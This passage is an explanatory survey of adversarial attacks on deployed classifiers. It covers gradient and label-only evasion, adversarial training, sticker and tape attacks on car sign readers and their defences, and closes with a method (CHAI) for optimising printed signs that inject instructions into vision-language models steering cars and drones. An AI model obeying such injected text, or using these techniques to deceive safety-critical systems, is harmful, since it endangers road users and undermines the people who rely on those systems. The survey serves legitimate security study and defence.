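# Adversarial attacks on deployed classifiers: road signs, nudity filters, malware, spam and ad blocking

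## How a classifier is evaded and how an attack is described

A classifier is a program, usually learned from examples, that assigns an input to a category. It might label an email as spam or not spam, a file as malicious or harmless, or a camera image as a particular kind of road sign. Email providers, antivirus companies, social networks and carmakers use classifiers because the inputs arrive too fast or are too numerous for people to check. Many of these inputs come from people who would profit from a wrong answer, such as spammers who want their messages delivered and malware authors who want their files to run. An evasion attack changes an input to an already trained classifier so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. The research field that studies such attacks is called adversarial machine learning.

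*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, traces early instances of evasion to 1988 and, for spam filters, to 2004. The modern method dates from 2013, when two groups independently turned the search for an evasive input into an optimisation problem. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, the later online edition of their 2013 paper) describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) covers images and introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input altered, often slightly, so that a model misclassifies it but a person would not.

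For every picture and every network they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a nearly identical picture that the network misclassified. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered copy an ostrich. Random noise was much less effective: a network still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it got none right after carefully chosen changes about sixteen times smaller.

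### Features, score and threshold

A classifier works on numbers that describe the input, called features. In the PDF detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked, each of the about 100 features was the count of one keyword in the file's internal structure. The classifier combines the features into a single score and compares it with a threshold. A file is classified as malicious if its score is above the threshold and legitimate if it is below. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight learned in training and adds up the results.

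Lowering the threshold lets fewer malicious files through (misses) but flags more harmless ones (false positives). As long as the scores of malicious and harmless files overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors. False positives usually limit how low the threshold can be set, because harmless inputs are so numerous. A service that scans a million harmless files a day at a false-positive rate of 0.5% wrongly flags 5,000 of them. This is why Biggio and colleagues held that rate at 0.5% and then measured how misses rose as the attacker changed more of the file. Without a fixed rate, a detector that flagged nearly every file could look secure.

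### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier might have 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and flag any input that scores above zero. If a malicious input scores 1.5, the attacker can shift every feature by 0.02, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, but all 1,000 together lower it by 2, to −0.5, and the input passes.

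Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule that changing each of n features with average weight m by ε moves the score by ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows with the number of features. With ten features instead of a thousand, the same shift would move the score by only 0.02. The direction matters just as much, since shifts of 0.02 with random signs across a thousand features mostly cancel and would typically move the score by about 0.06.

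An attacker who can change each feature by a large amount needs to change fewer features. The attack on the linear PDF detector raised the count of the most heavily weighted keyword to a cap, then moved on to the next keyword. The detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 added keywords.

A neural network has no such fixed list of weights, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. Calculus supplies a local substitute. The gradient gives, for each feature, how fast the output changes if that feature moves slightly from its present value. An attack that uses this information is a gradient-based attack. The best-known simple version, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

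x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the network's internal parameters and J a measure of the network's error. The attack changes every feature by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, repeats the step many times. After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient and trims the total change back to the permitted size (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, 2024).

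A gradient-based attack can also stall when the gradient is close to zero. In the PDF experiments, the neural network's score was nearly flat over large regions, so the plain attack stalled on most files. Biggio and colleagues got it working again by adding a term that pulled the file towards the features of known legitimate files.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost like linear classifiers, but this explanation has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption and found that an image and its attacked copy lie in different linear pieces of the network's function, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum above is therefore exact for linear classifiers and only an intuition for neural networks, although the attack derived from it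 works on both.

### What the attacker knows and when the attack happens

Computing a gradient requires access to the model itself. A white-box attacker has this access and knows the model's inner workings, while a black-box attacker can at most see its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box, such as knowing a network's design but not its parameters. Some services return a numerical score, which lets an attacker estimate the gradient from many small trials. A label-only attack, also called "decision-based", uses only the predicted label.

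Label-only attacks locate the boundary between a classifier's verdicts. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it passes, and repeatedly tests the midpoint between them to find where the verdict flips. The attacker then tries other directions to find a boundary point closer to the blocked input. Each input submitted to the classifier counts as one query. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, report that the first such attack needed over 100,000 queries and that later ones cut this by one to three orders of magnitude. In their own tests on an image classifier, the median number of queries ranged from 328 to 9,731, depending on the attack method and how they measured the size of the change to the image.

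A transfer attack avoids most or all of these queries. The attacker builds the evasive input on a substitute model and then uses it against the real, unseen one. Szegedy and colleagues were surprised to find that this works even between networks trained on separate data. Its success varies widely. Among six models trained on handwritten digits, examples made for one caused error rates of 2% to 87% on another. Biggio and colleagues had steadier results with PDFs. They trained substitutes on 100 files labelled by the target, and evaded the target only slightly less often than with full knowledge of it.

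All of these attacks leave the trained classifier unchanged. A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker inserts examples into the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. A spammer evades a finished filter by rewording a message to get past it, but could also poison the filter by getting mislabelled messages into its training data.

Colour terms such as "black-box" can be ambiguous. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences and found "black-box" applied both to attackers with no substitute data and to attackers who already had trained models for the same task. These attackers are very different, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which kind achieved it, against what target and with what feedback.

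### Adversarial training and its price

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which generates attacked examples during training, labels them correctly, and trains the classifier on them alongside ordinary examples. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted attacked and ordinary examples equally and reduced their network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The new network's average confidence in its remaining errors was 81.4%. Many more sophisticated defences have since failed against attackers who adapted to them, and Eykholt and colleagues conclude that adversarial training remains the simplest way to gain measurable resistance.

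Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four test settings, or from 4.0 to 14.0 points counting only exact design matches. On CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten categories of small images, the most robust model classified 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary model classified 99.5% of clean images correctly, so the robust model made roughly thirteen times as many mistakes on them.

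The same tension applies to spam and malware filters, although these figures are not their false-positive rates. Biggio and colleagues expected that a more secure detector would probably have to produce more false positives, the error that operators can least tolerate.

Training on attacked examples also takes more computation, because each example has to be constructed first, and an attack of ten gradient steps adds ten passes through the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used 500 million training samples to reach 73.71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. One-step attacks require far less computation, but the training can fail without any visible sign. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained this way kept 84.89% accuracy on clean images but scored 0.00% against a strong attack.

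Even successful training protects a classifier only against the kind of change used in that training. The CIFAR-10 figures above are for changes of at most 8 steps out of 255 to each pixel value. A sticker on a sign, or a block of code added to a program, is outside that limit.

### Changes that have to work in the world

In practice, an attacker changes features indirectly, by changing the image, program or message they are computed from, although the arithmetic so far assumes that the attacker can set them at will. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the space of these actual objects the problem space, and distinguishes it from the feature space, which contains the numbers the classifier uses. For software, there is generally no way to compute a working program from a desired list of features. Adding real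 code to change one feature also introduces others that the attacker did not choose, which the paper calls side-effect features.

The problem-space constraint requires that an altered input still work in the real world. Pierazzi and colleagues divide it into four parts: which changes the attacker can make, what the input must still do, whether it looks plausible to a person, and whether it survives processing that doesn't use machine learning.

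The constraints on altering an image are fairly mild. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, the result must still look like a picture, and the alteration must survive compression. Programs are much harder to alter because one careless deletion can stop them from running. Malware authors therefore tend to add material, but the additions must also withstand inspection. One published attack on Android malware detectors declared extra permissions that the app never used, and a simple check for unused permissions would strip them out. A spam email must still persuade its reader, so a spammer can replace or add only so many words to evade a filter before the offer stops making sense.

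### The model inside a system

A product seldom consists of a classifier alone. Other software prepares the model's input, and rules decide what to do with its output. A list of signatures may catch known threats before they reach the model. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore distinguish the machine-learning model from the machine-learning system around it. They also distinguish success at the model level (a wrong output) from success at the system level (the whole product does what the attacker wants).

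Model errors and system failures can occur separately. A spam message that the model misclassifies may still be blocked because its sender has a bad reputation. One attack on object recognition exploited the step that shrinks images before classification, so that shrinking the picture turned it into a different one. The model labelled the shrunken image correctly, but the system still misidentified the original.

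Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, observe that the vast majority of studies examine standalone neural networks. Only 20% of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed experimented on real systems. Eykholt and colleagues show that studying the model alone can hide unrealistic assumptions about the attacker. Their example is a published attack on a hospital program that detects improper access to patient records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse has white-box access to the detector and knows much of the access log. Even 30% of an average week's log is about 24,700 requests, while a physician who sees 20 patients a day would witness about 140 in a week. Anyone with the assumed access would be more like a member of the IT staff than a doctor or nurse, and could probably bypass the detector altogether.

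Worst-case tests make sense because a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. Such a test gives an upper limit on what an attacker could do, but very little evidence of how likely anyone is to do it.

Laboratory and deployed systems differ most in the feedback they give an attacker. Label-only attacks assume a prompt and truthful verdict on every query, but many real systems don't provide one. An alarm may go to an administrator who blocks the account days later, or the response may depend on several components at once. Apruzzese and colleagues call these systems "invisible", because the people subject to them may not know whether anything happened, when, or why. Facebook puts several layers of checks around its content classifiers, so a blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer was responsible. Such limited feedback makes it very difficult to search for a decision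 boundary by repeated halving.

Queries can also give the attacker away. Debenedetti and colleagues found that at least half of the queries in existing label-only attacks get flagged, and on a platform that suspends accounts a flag costs far more than an ordinary upload. They write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where the Qs count queries, c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged the additional cost of a flagged one. Their most economical existing attack used 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged. Suppose an upload costs a tenth of a cent and each flag costs a dollar for a replacement account. The attack then costs about $244, nearly all of it for the flags. Debenedetti and colleagues designed variants with 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, some of which need vastly more unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that these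 are not free either, since the stealthy attacks can generate millions of them for every hundred flags.

Security researchers describe an attacker through a threat model, which conventionally sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. Apruzzese and colleagues want costs and benefits in it as well, on the grounds that people attack when they expect to come out ahead. For any particular case, that comes down to five questions:

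- Who attacks?
- What access do they have, and what feedback do they get?
- What does an attempt cost, in money, time and skill?
- What is success worth to them?
- What does failure cost them?

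## Altered road signs tested against cars on sale

Many new cars have traffic sign recognition, which uses a forward-facing camera and software to find road signs, read them and show the result on the dashboard. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found evidence of the feature at 13 or more of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. An attacker can reach the classifier without touching the car, because anyone can put a sticker on a road sign. The attacker has less control than when editing an image file, where every pixel can be set exactly, because the printer, the daylight, the lens and the shrinking distance to the sign all affect how the sticker looks to the classifier.

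### Stickers that survive a change of view

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known early answer to this problem. It describes Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), an algorithm that computes a pattern of black and white stickers to make a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

A pattern tuned to a single photograph may stop working as soon as the camera moves. The team therefore optimised one pattern against many pictures of the sign at once. They photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then added artificial variety by cropping, brightening and distorting the pictures. RP2 searches for the pattern δ that minimises

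λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over all pictures of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

Here xᵢ is one picture of the sign, f the classifier, y* the label the attacker wants, and J a measure of how far the classifier's output is from that label. Tᵢ rotates and scales the pattern to match the sign in picture i. The mask M confines the pattern to chosen patches of the sign, which the team shaped like graffiti so that passers-by would ignore them. The first term keeps the pattern small, λ sets the weight of that term, and NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Averaging over the pictures makes the pattern robust, because a pattern that fools the classifier from only one viewpoint scores badly.

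Eykholt and colleagues ran this white-box attack on two classifiers they had built. The main one recognised 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. From 15 fixed positions, 5 to 40 feet away, the best sticker design produced the false speed limit every time. For a moving test, the team mounted a smartphone on a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth video frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. On the second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, the success rates were 80% from fixed positions and 87.5% in the moving test.

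The experiment used the car only to carry the phone and did not test the car's own electronics. The researchers cut the stop sign out of each frame by hand before classifying it. With roughly random crops, the stickers made the American classifier report the intended speed limit in 70% of cases and the other classifier in 60%. Both classifiers still failed to report a stop sign at least 90% of the time.

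Cropping matters because a car needs a detector, a program that locates and names the signs in a whole scene. Within months, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs did not fool two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The paper argued that detectors would be much harder to attack because a detector draws its own box around the sign, in a slightly different place each time, and the pattern has to work in all of those positions.

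The RP2 team responded with a stronger attack in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), this time against YOLO v2, which divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes in each. To hide a stop sign, the attack has to push the highest stop-sign probability among all 1,805 boxes below the detection threshold. The team added simulated changes of position, size and perspective to the optimisation. The new stickers hid the sign in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. A poster covering the whole sign did slightly better and also transferred to Faster R-CNN, hiding the sign in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. These results hold for distances up to 30 feet, which a car at 30 mph covers in about two thirds of a second.

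Much of the later research has also tested models of this kind. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put patches along the edge of the sign, where drivers are less likely to look, and fooled academic classifiers up to 90% of the time. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, displayed patterns in near-infrared light, which some cameras detect but people can't see, and fooled 12 models from up to 20 metres away. Because these figures come from tests on models, they don't establish whether a car on sale would display the wrong sign.

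### A test track and a strip of tape

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes a test-track attack by Harman, a supplier of car electronics, on the sign reader of a production car. The team knew nothing about the car's software and could not easily practise on the reader, because it worked only while the car was moving. So they used a substitute model to design altered speed-limit signs, and screened them before printing. They showed about 1,500 candidates on a television, filmed the screen from many angles, and kept the roughly 100 that fooled a second classifier from more than 90% of the positions. They picked the final set from these by eye.

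They placed the printed signs around the track among unaltered ones, drove laps at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal network. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the sign reader, and those worked on almost every lap. The successes included an unplanned one, in which the sign reader froze for about a minute. Signs that the car ignored counted as failures.

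The 40% is a share of a heavily filtered set, measured on one unnamed car, so it is a poor guide to how well an average altered sign would work. But an attacker needs only one sign that works reliably, and the screening required no access to the target.

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the most famous test, which used much simpler means. The security company's 18 months of research ended with the Mobileye EyeQ3, the camera system in Tesla's 2016 Model S and Model X. The team first developed stickers against its own webcam classifier, and these fooled the Teslas almost immediately. The researchers then removed stickers to find out when the attack would stop working. The car's display still showed 85 when the only alteration to a 35 mph sign was a strip of black tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3.

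By then the attack no longer required calculation. The tape makes a 3 look somewhat more like an 8, and Mobileye argued that a person could have misread the sign too, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*. McAfee replies in effect that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had changed it. Whether this is an adversarial example in the strict sense is debatable, but the commercial product was easier to fool than the laboratory's webcam classifier, which had needed four stickers in particular places.

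MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* overstated the result by reporting that both cars sped up by 50 mph. In McAfee's own account, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph and the driver braked well before it got there. The driver also had to double-tap a lever to engage the cruise control at the speed the camera had read, and the attack seemed to work only on the first version of that feature.

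Tesla said it would not fix that generation of hardware. McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera and saw no such misreading, though it calls this testing "very limited". This result shows only that the newer camera resisted the particular changes McAfee tried.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Each of these tests covered one supplier's system or one car. Wang and colleagues ran the first broad comparison, on four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They named five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but did not disclose which four they tested or which result belongs to which car. The paper calls the tested cars Car 1 to Car 4. Car 1 recognised stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognised speed limit signs, and Car 2 recognised both.

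The team focused on hiding attacks, which make a real sign go undetected. They chose the three published methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests. These were the 2018 version of RP2, SIB from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), and FTE from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which had reported success against one unidentified commercial car. None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. On the original test models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the published versions, and the rebuilt SIB performed considerably better.

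They then generated each attack on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which made 30 combinations of five car and sign pairings, three attacks and two substitutes. For each combination, the researchers drove towards the altered sign three times on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons. They started about 50 metres away and drove at 5 mph, the roof's speed limit. An attack succeeded if the car did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign. The timing for speed limits was different because these cars display a new limit only once they are halfway past the sign.

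All four cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Twenty-eight of the 30 attack combinations failed in all three runs, and two succeeded in all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67%.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

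Both successes hid the stop sign from Car 2. RP2 worked when the team built it on Faster R-CNN but failed when they used YOLO v5, and the reverse was true of SIB. Neither attack hid a speed-limit sign from that car. The attack with the best published record failed in every test, so an attacker who relied on the original papers would have chosen badly. An attacker who could try several signs on Car 2 would have found a stop sign that the car missed on every run.

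The two averages in the table measure different things. The original papers counted the share of video frames in which a model missed the sign, while the car tests counted whole approaches. The car tests also had few runs, and an attack that works half the time would fail three runs in a row one time in eight. Wang and colleagues could not add many runs without the light changing. They expected more runs to give the same results, since each approach contains many chances to detect the sign. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every vehicle sold by all five candidate brands, including one they did not test.

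### Why a stored sign is hard to hide

Looking for an explanation, Wang and colleagues found that some of the cars store a sign together with its location and clear it only after passing that place, however long that takes. They call this spatial memorisation, and earlier attack research had not considered it. To test for it, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds they drove past the empty spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most. Car 1 showed no spatial memorisation.

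With spatial memorisation, a single detection puts a sign into the car's memory. A hiding attack therefore has to work throughout the approach, while an appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that is not there, has to work only once.

The usual success rate is an average over all frames, so it does not show this difference. An attack that always fails in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half would average 50%. On a car with spatial memorisation, a hiding attack with this record would never succeed, because the car would already have stored the real sign, while an appearing attack would always succeed.

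Wang and colleagues therefore proposed two system-level measures. Let d be the distance from which the model normally detects the sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest time in which the car can store a detection. The approach then contains m = d/(v·t) moments at which storage could happen. The researchers divide the distance into n segments and measure the share of frames, fᵢ, in which the attack works in each one. The estimated success rates are

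SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(m/n) for hiding, and

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n) for appearing,

where ∏ means multiplying over all n segments. Take an approach with ten independent moments. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment fails at all ten with that same probability, so it succeeds in about 65% of approaches.

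The formulas sharply lower the published hiding results when applied to real measurements. RP2 hid a stop sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its white-box average falls from 56.8% to 6.6% at the system level, and SIB's falls from 87.1% to 45.1%. When the team transferred the three attacks to six other models, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the results on the cars.

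SIB has both a hiding and an appearing version. In the white-box setting, the hiding version looks about three times as effective as the appearing version when counted by frames. But the system-level estimates are higher for the appearing version, at 87.6% against 45.1% for hiding. After transfer to other models, the gap widens to 64.2% for appearing against 12.4% for hiding.

These are estimates, and the formulas treat the moments as independent. Successive frames show the same sign in the same light, so an attack that works in one frame is likely to work in the next. Hiding a sign is therefore easier than the formulas predict, and making a false one appear is harder. By the paper's own reasoning, the slow rooftop tests also made hiding a sign harder, because they gave the car more time to detect it. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph. If the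 car has one chance per second to store the sign, and the attack has a 90% chance of preventing it each time, the sign would stay hidden about 10% of the time at 5 mph and about 66% of the time at 30 mph.

Spatial memorisation cannot fully explain the failed attacks. Every attack on Car 1 failed even though it lacks this feature, and the only car that any attack fooled, Car 2, has it. The failures on Car 1 suggest that the patterns transferred poorly to its detector, but the researchers could not inspect the commercial software to check.

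It is still unknown how storing a reading affects the result when a car misreads one sign as another, as in McAfee's tape test. The result would depend on what the car reads just before it reaches the sign if later readings replace the stored one, or on what it reads earliest if the first reading stays.

### Posters that register as road signs

An appearing attack also has practical advantages, because the attacker needs no access to a real sign and could put the pattern on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt. Earlier versions looked like noisy, discoloured signs and attracted attention. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make patterns that could pass for logos or street art. Their method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written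 descriptions.

The description keeps some features of a road sign and replaces those that people notice most, for example by asking for a ghost in place of the word STOP. The method then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal starting point to raise the score that a substitute detector gives to the target sign, while keeping the picture close to the new part of the description so that the word STOP does not reappear. The approach exploits a difference between people and detectors. When the text was removed from the description of a stop sign, people still identified a stop sign in only 19% of judgements, but the detector did so in 82% of cases.

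The resulting posters were noticeable. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a picture of an ordinary stop sign. Only 41% thought the DiffSign picture was likely to appear in daily life.

Ma and colleagues report a success rate of 83.3% for a laboratory model and 97% for two commercial cars. The laboratory figure is the average share of video frames in which the model detected the false sign in physical tests, across different distances, angles and light. The rate for the speed-limit poster stayed above 96% even at night, but the rate for the stop-sign poster dropped from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% in the dark. For the commercial tests, the team drove each car past a poster ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the poster in front of the car or off to the side. The false sign was either a 5 km/h speed limit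 or a "children crossing" warning, and an observer in the back seat watched whether it appeared on a display. Between runs, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared.

The gap between 97% and the 6.67% for hiding agrees with the prediction that appearing attacks are easier, but does not really test it. DiffSign is a newer and better attack. In a computer simulation with eight detectors, it averaged 82.7%, compared with 17.0% for the older appearing version of SIB. The signs, and possibly the cars, also differed between the two car studies. The speed-limit poster worked in nearly every frame, so it would probably have succeeded even on a car with no spatial memorisation.

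A better test would use a weak appearing attack, one that works in perhaps a third of frames, and check whether the car still shows the false sign on almost every run. The stop-sign poster at night is close to such an attack. Ma and colleagues say that spatial memorisation could raise its success rate from 47.8% to 100%, but they tested the cars in daylight and without a stop sign. The comparison also needs a hiding attack of similar quality, tested on the same cars. For now, the formulas give good reason to expect appearing attacks to be easier than hiding attacks, and the car tests show that one appearing attack works very well on two cars in good light.

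### Defences for sign readers

Defenders can train the model differently, clean up the image before the model receives it, or combine several models. With each approach, it is hard to stop the attack without making the system miss ordinary signs.

Ma and colleagues tried three image-cleaning programs that look for suspicious patches and remove them. The strictest, NutNet, reduced DiffSign's success rate to 44%, but the sign reader then detected only 4% of genuine signs. A gentler program, NAPGuard, preserved 97% of genuine signs but left the attack's success rate at 83%. Such programs often look for noisy textures or square patches, which a picture resembling a logo doesn't have. A more promising approach compared the meaning of a picture with the detector's output. It caught the DiffSign images without text but missed those with text.

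*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) changes how the classifier is trained instead. Its method, LAMDA, teaches a classifier to associate each sign with a verbal description, such as a red octagon that means stop. LAMDA requires no attacked examples and adds no computation while the car is driving. It was the only one of the ten methods compared that helped against every attack on every model. Its gains against RP2 were modest. On German signs, the four classifiers labelled between 50% and 67% of the attacked images correctly without LAMDA, and 2 to 5 percentage points more with it. The comparison left out adversarial training. The researchers also reused attacks built on other models, so the results do not show how LAMDA would fare against an attacker who knew about it.

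In a third defence, *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses random numbers to generate a new set of slightly different detectors for each video frame, so that a pattern tuned to one is less likely to fool the others. The main drawback is speed. On a computer of the kind that fits in a vehicle, one detector processed 66.9 frames per second, but ten together processed only 5.4, so a car at 30 mph would travel about 2.5 metres between frames. Wu and colleagues therefore offer a second mode that runs a single detector and switches on the full set when an object suddenly disappears from view. The trigger works only if the detector has already found the sign at least once.

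Lowering the detection threshold would recover some hidden signs but add false positives. Wu and colleagues therefore also look at how much the detectors disagree, which helps tell an attacked sign from background clutter.

Spatial memorisation affects the value of all these defences. As Wang and colleagues point out, a defence against hiding has to work at only one moment of the approach, because the car then stores the sign, while a defence against false signs has to work at every moment. A defence that recovers hidden signs but adds a few false detections may therefore not be worth using in a car that stores them. AdROD is designed for attacks on signs and other objects that really exist, so it does not cover the appearing attack, which is probably easier than the hiding attack.

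### What a misread sign changes

The consequences depend on what the car does with the reading. In the tests by Wang and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, the car's display either omitted a sign or wrongly showed one. Neither study measured a change in the speed of a real car. If a car also sounds a warning above the limit, a false 5 km/h sign would set it off needlessly, and a false 85 would keep it silent while the driver was speeding. The cruise control in the 2016 Teslas could adopt the limit that the camera had read, but only if the driver requested it.

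McAfee switched from stop signs to speed limit signs because, by its account, cars in 2020 did not yet brake for stop signs. Some newer systems do try to respond to signs automatically, and Ma and colleagues tested this case in a driving simulator. The car stopped for the DiffSign poster in all ten runs, but never for older attacks that also try to make a detector see a false sign. It detected an older pattern only at close range, too late to affect its driving. A single brief detection may therefore be enough to put a false sign on the dashboard, but stopping the car requires earlier and steadier detection.

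A map with stored speed limits could catch some of these errors, such as a reading of 85 mph on a street where the limit is 35. It would help less with temporary limits at roadworks, which it may not contain. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the brands they tested combine the camera with a map or any other source to read signs. Maps also cannot be the reason the attacks failed in their tests, because no map would include a sign on the roof of a parking structure. Radar and laser sensors can prevent some collisions after a wrong reading by detecting an obstacle or a vehicle ahead, but they are of little use for reading the number on a sign.

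The driver is therefore the main safeguard in cars like these. A person can see a stop sign that the software has missed, and can override cruise control if it starts to accelerate. The McAfee researcher did so without difficulty, and the company told Fortune (2020) that the flaw posed no serious risk to motorists. Sudden braking for a false sign would be harder to correct, because the driver behind also has to react. A driverless car has no one to make either correction.

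## Printed commands, interference with driverless cars, and motives on the road

An ordinary sign reader picks from a fixed list of signs, so an attacker can only make it misread a sign, report one that isn't there, or miss one. Some experimental cars and drones use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words. Developers hope these models will cope with situations nobody planned for, such as a road worker holding up a handwritten board. To do that, the model has to read any text in view and work out what it means for the vehicle.

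An attacker may also be able to give the model instructions by printing them on a poster, because the model converts the camera picture and the developer's written instructions into the same internal form and processes them together. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Forged instructions in emails exploit the same weakness in programs that read mail. UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes a project by its own researchers as the first academic study of the problem in robots and vehicles.

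### Finding a sign that works

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) set out in *CHAI* to design printed signs that would change a vehicle's decision when seen from many viewpoints. They assume a black-box attacker who can query the model with pictures and knows the developer's written instructions to it, which they argue often leak or appear in product documentation.

A blunt order on a placard can easily fail. In one street scene with pedestrians on the crossing, the model still told the car to stop when a sign urged it on, but the same words in other colours changed its decision. The team therefore searched over wording and appearance together, looking for the sign design π that maximises

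Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ]

Here Iᵢ is one picture of the scene, g(Iᵢ, π) is the same picture with the sign pasted in, p is the developer's instructions, f is the model's answer and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, so the sum is the number of pictures in which the sign works. As with the stop-sign stickers, using many pictures keeps the design from depending on one viewpoint. In a drone-landing task, signs tuned to a single picture worked 84% of the time on that picture but only 48% on new ones, while a design shared across pictures worked 73% of the time on the pictures it was tuned to and 71% on new ones.

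There are too many possible phrases to try them all, so the search has two stages. In the first stage, a separate language model proposes a short phrase, the software pastes it into the pictures in plain high-contrast lettering, and the target model answers. The separate model then uses the result to propose a different phrase. In these experiments, the attacker ended up with a list of at most ten phrases.

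The second stage chooses the phrase and the colours together. It uses the cross-entropy method, which samples designs at random, keeps the best and makes similar designs more likely in the next round. If six of the ten best designs have a dark background, about 60% of the next batch will too.

A sign's wording generally mattered more than its appearance. When the attacker wanted the car to drive on, phrases from the list worked 66% of the time in plain black and white, and the fully optimised sign worked 84% of the time. Colour mattered much more for drone landing, where optimising it raised the success rate from 25.5% to 73%.

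### Street photographs and a small robot car

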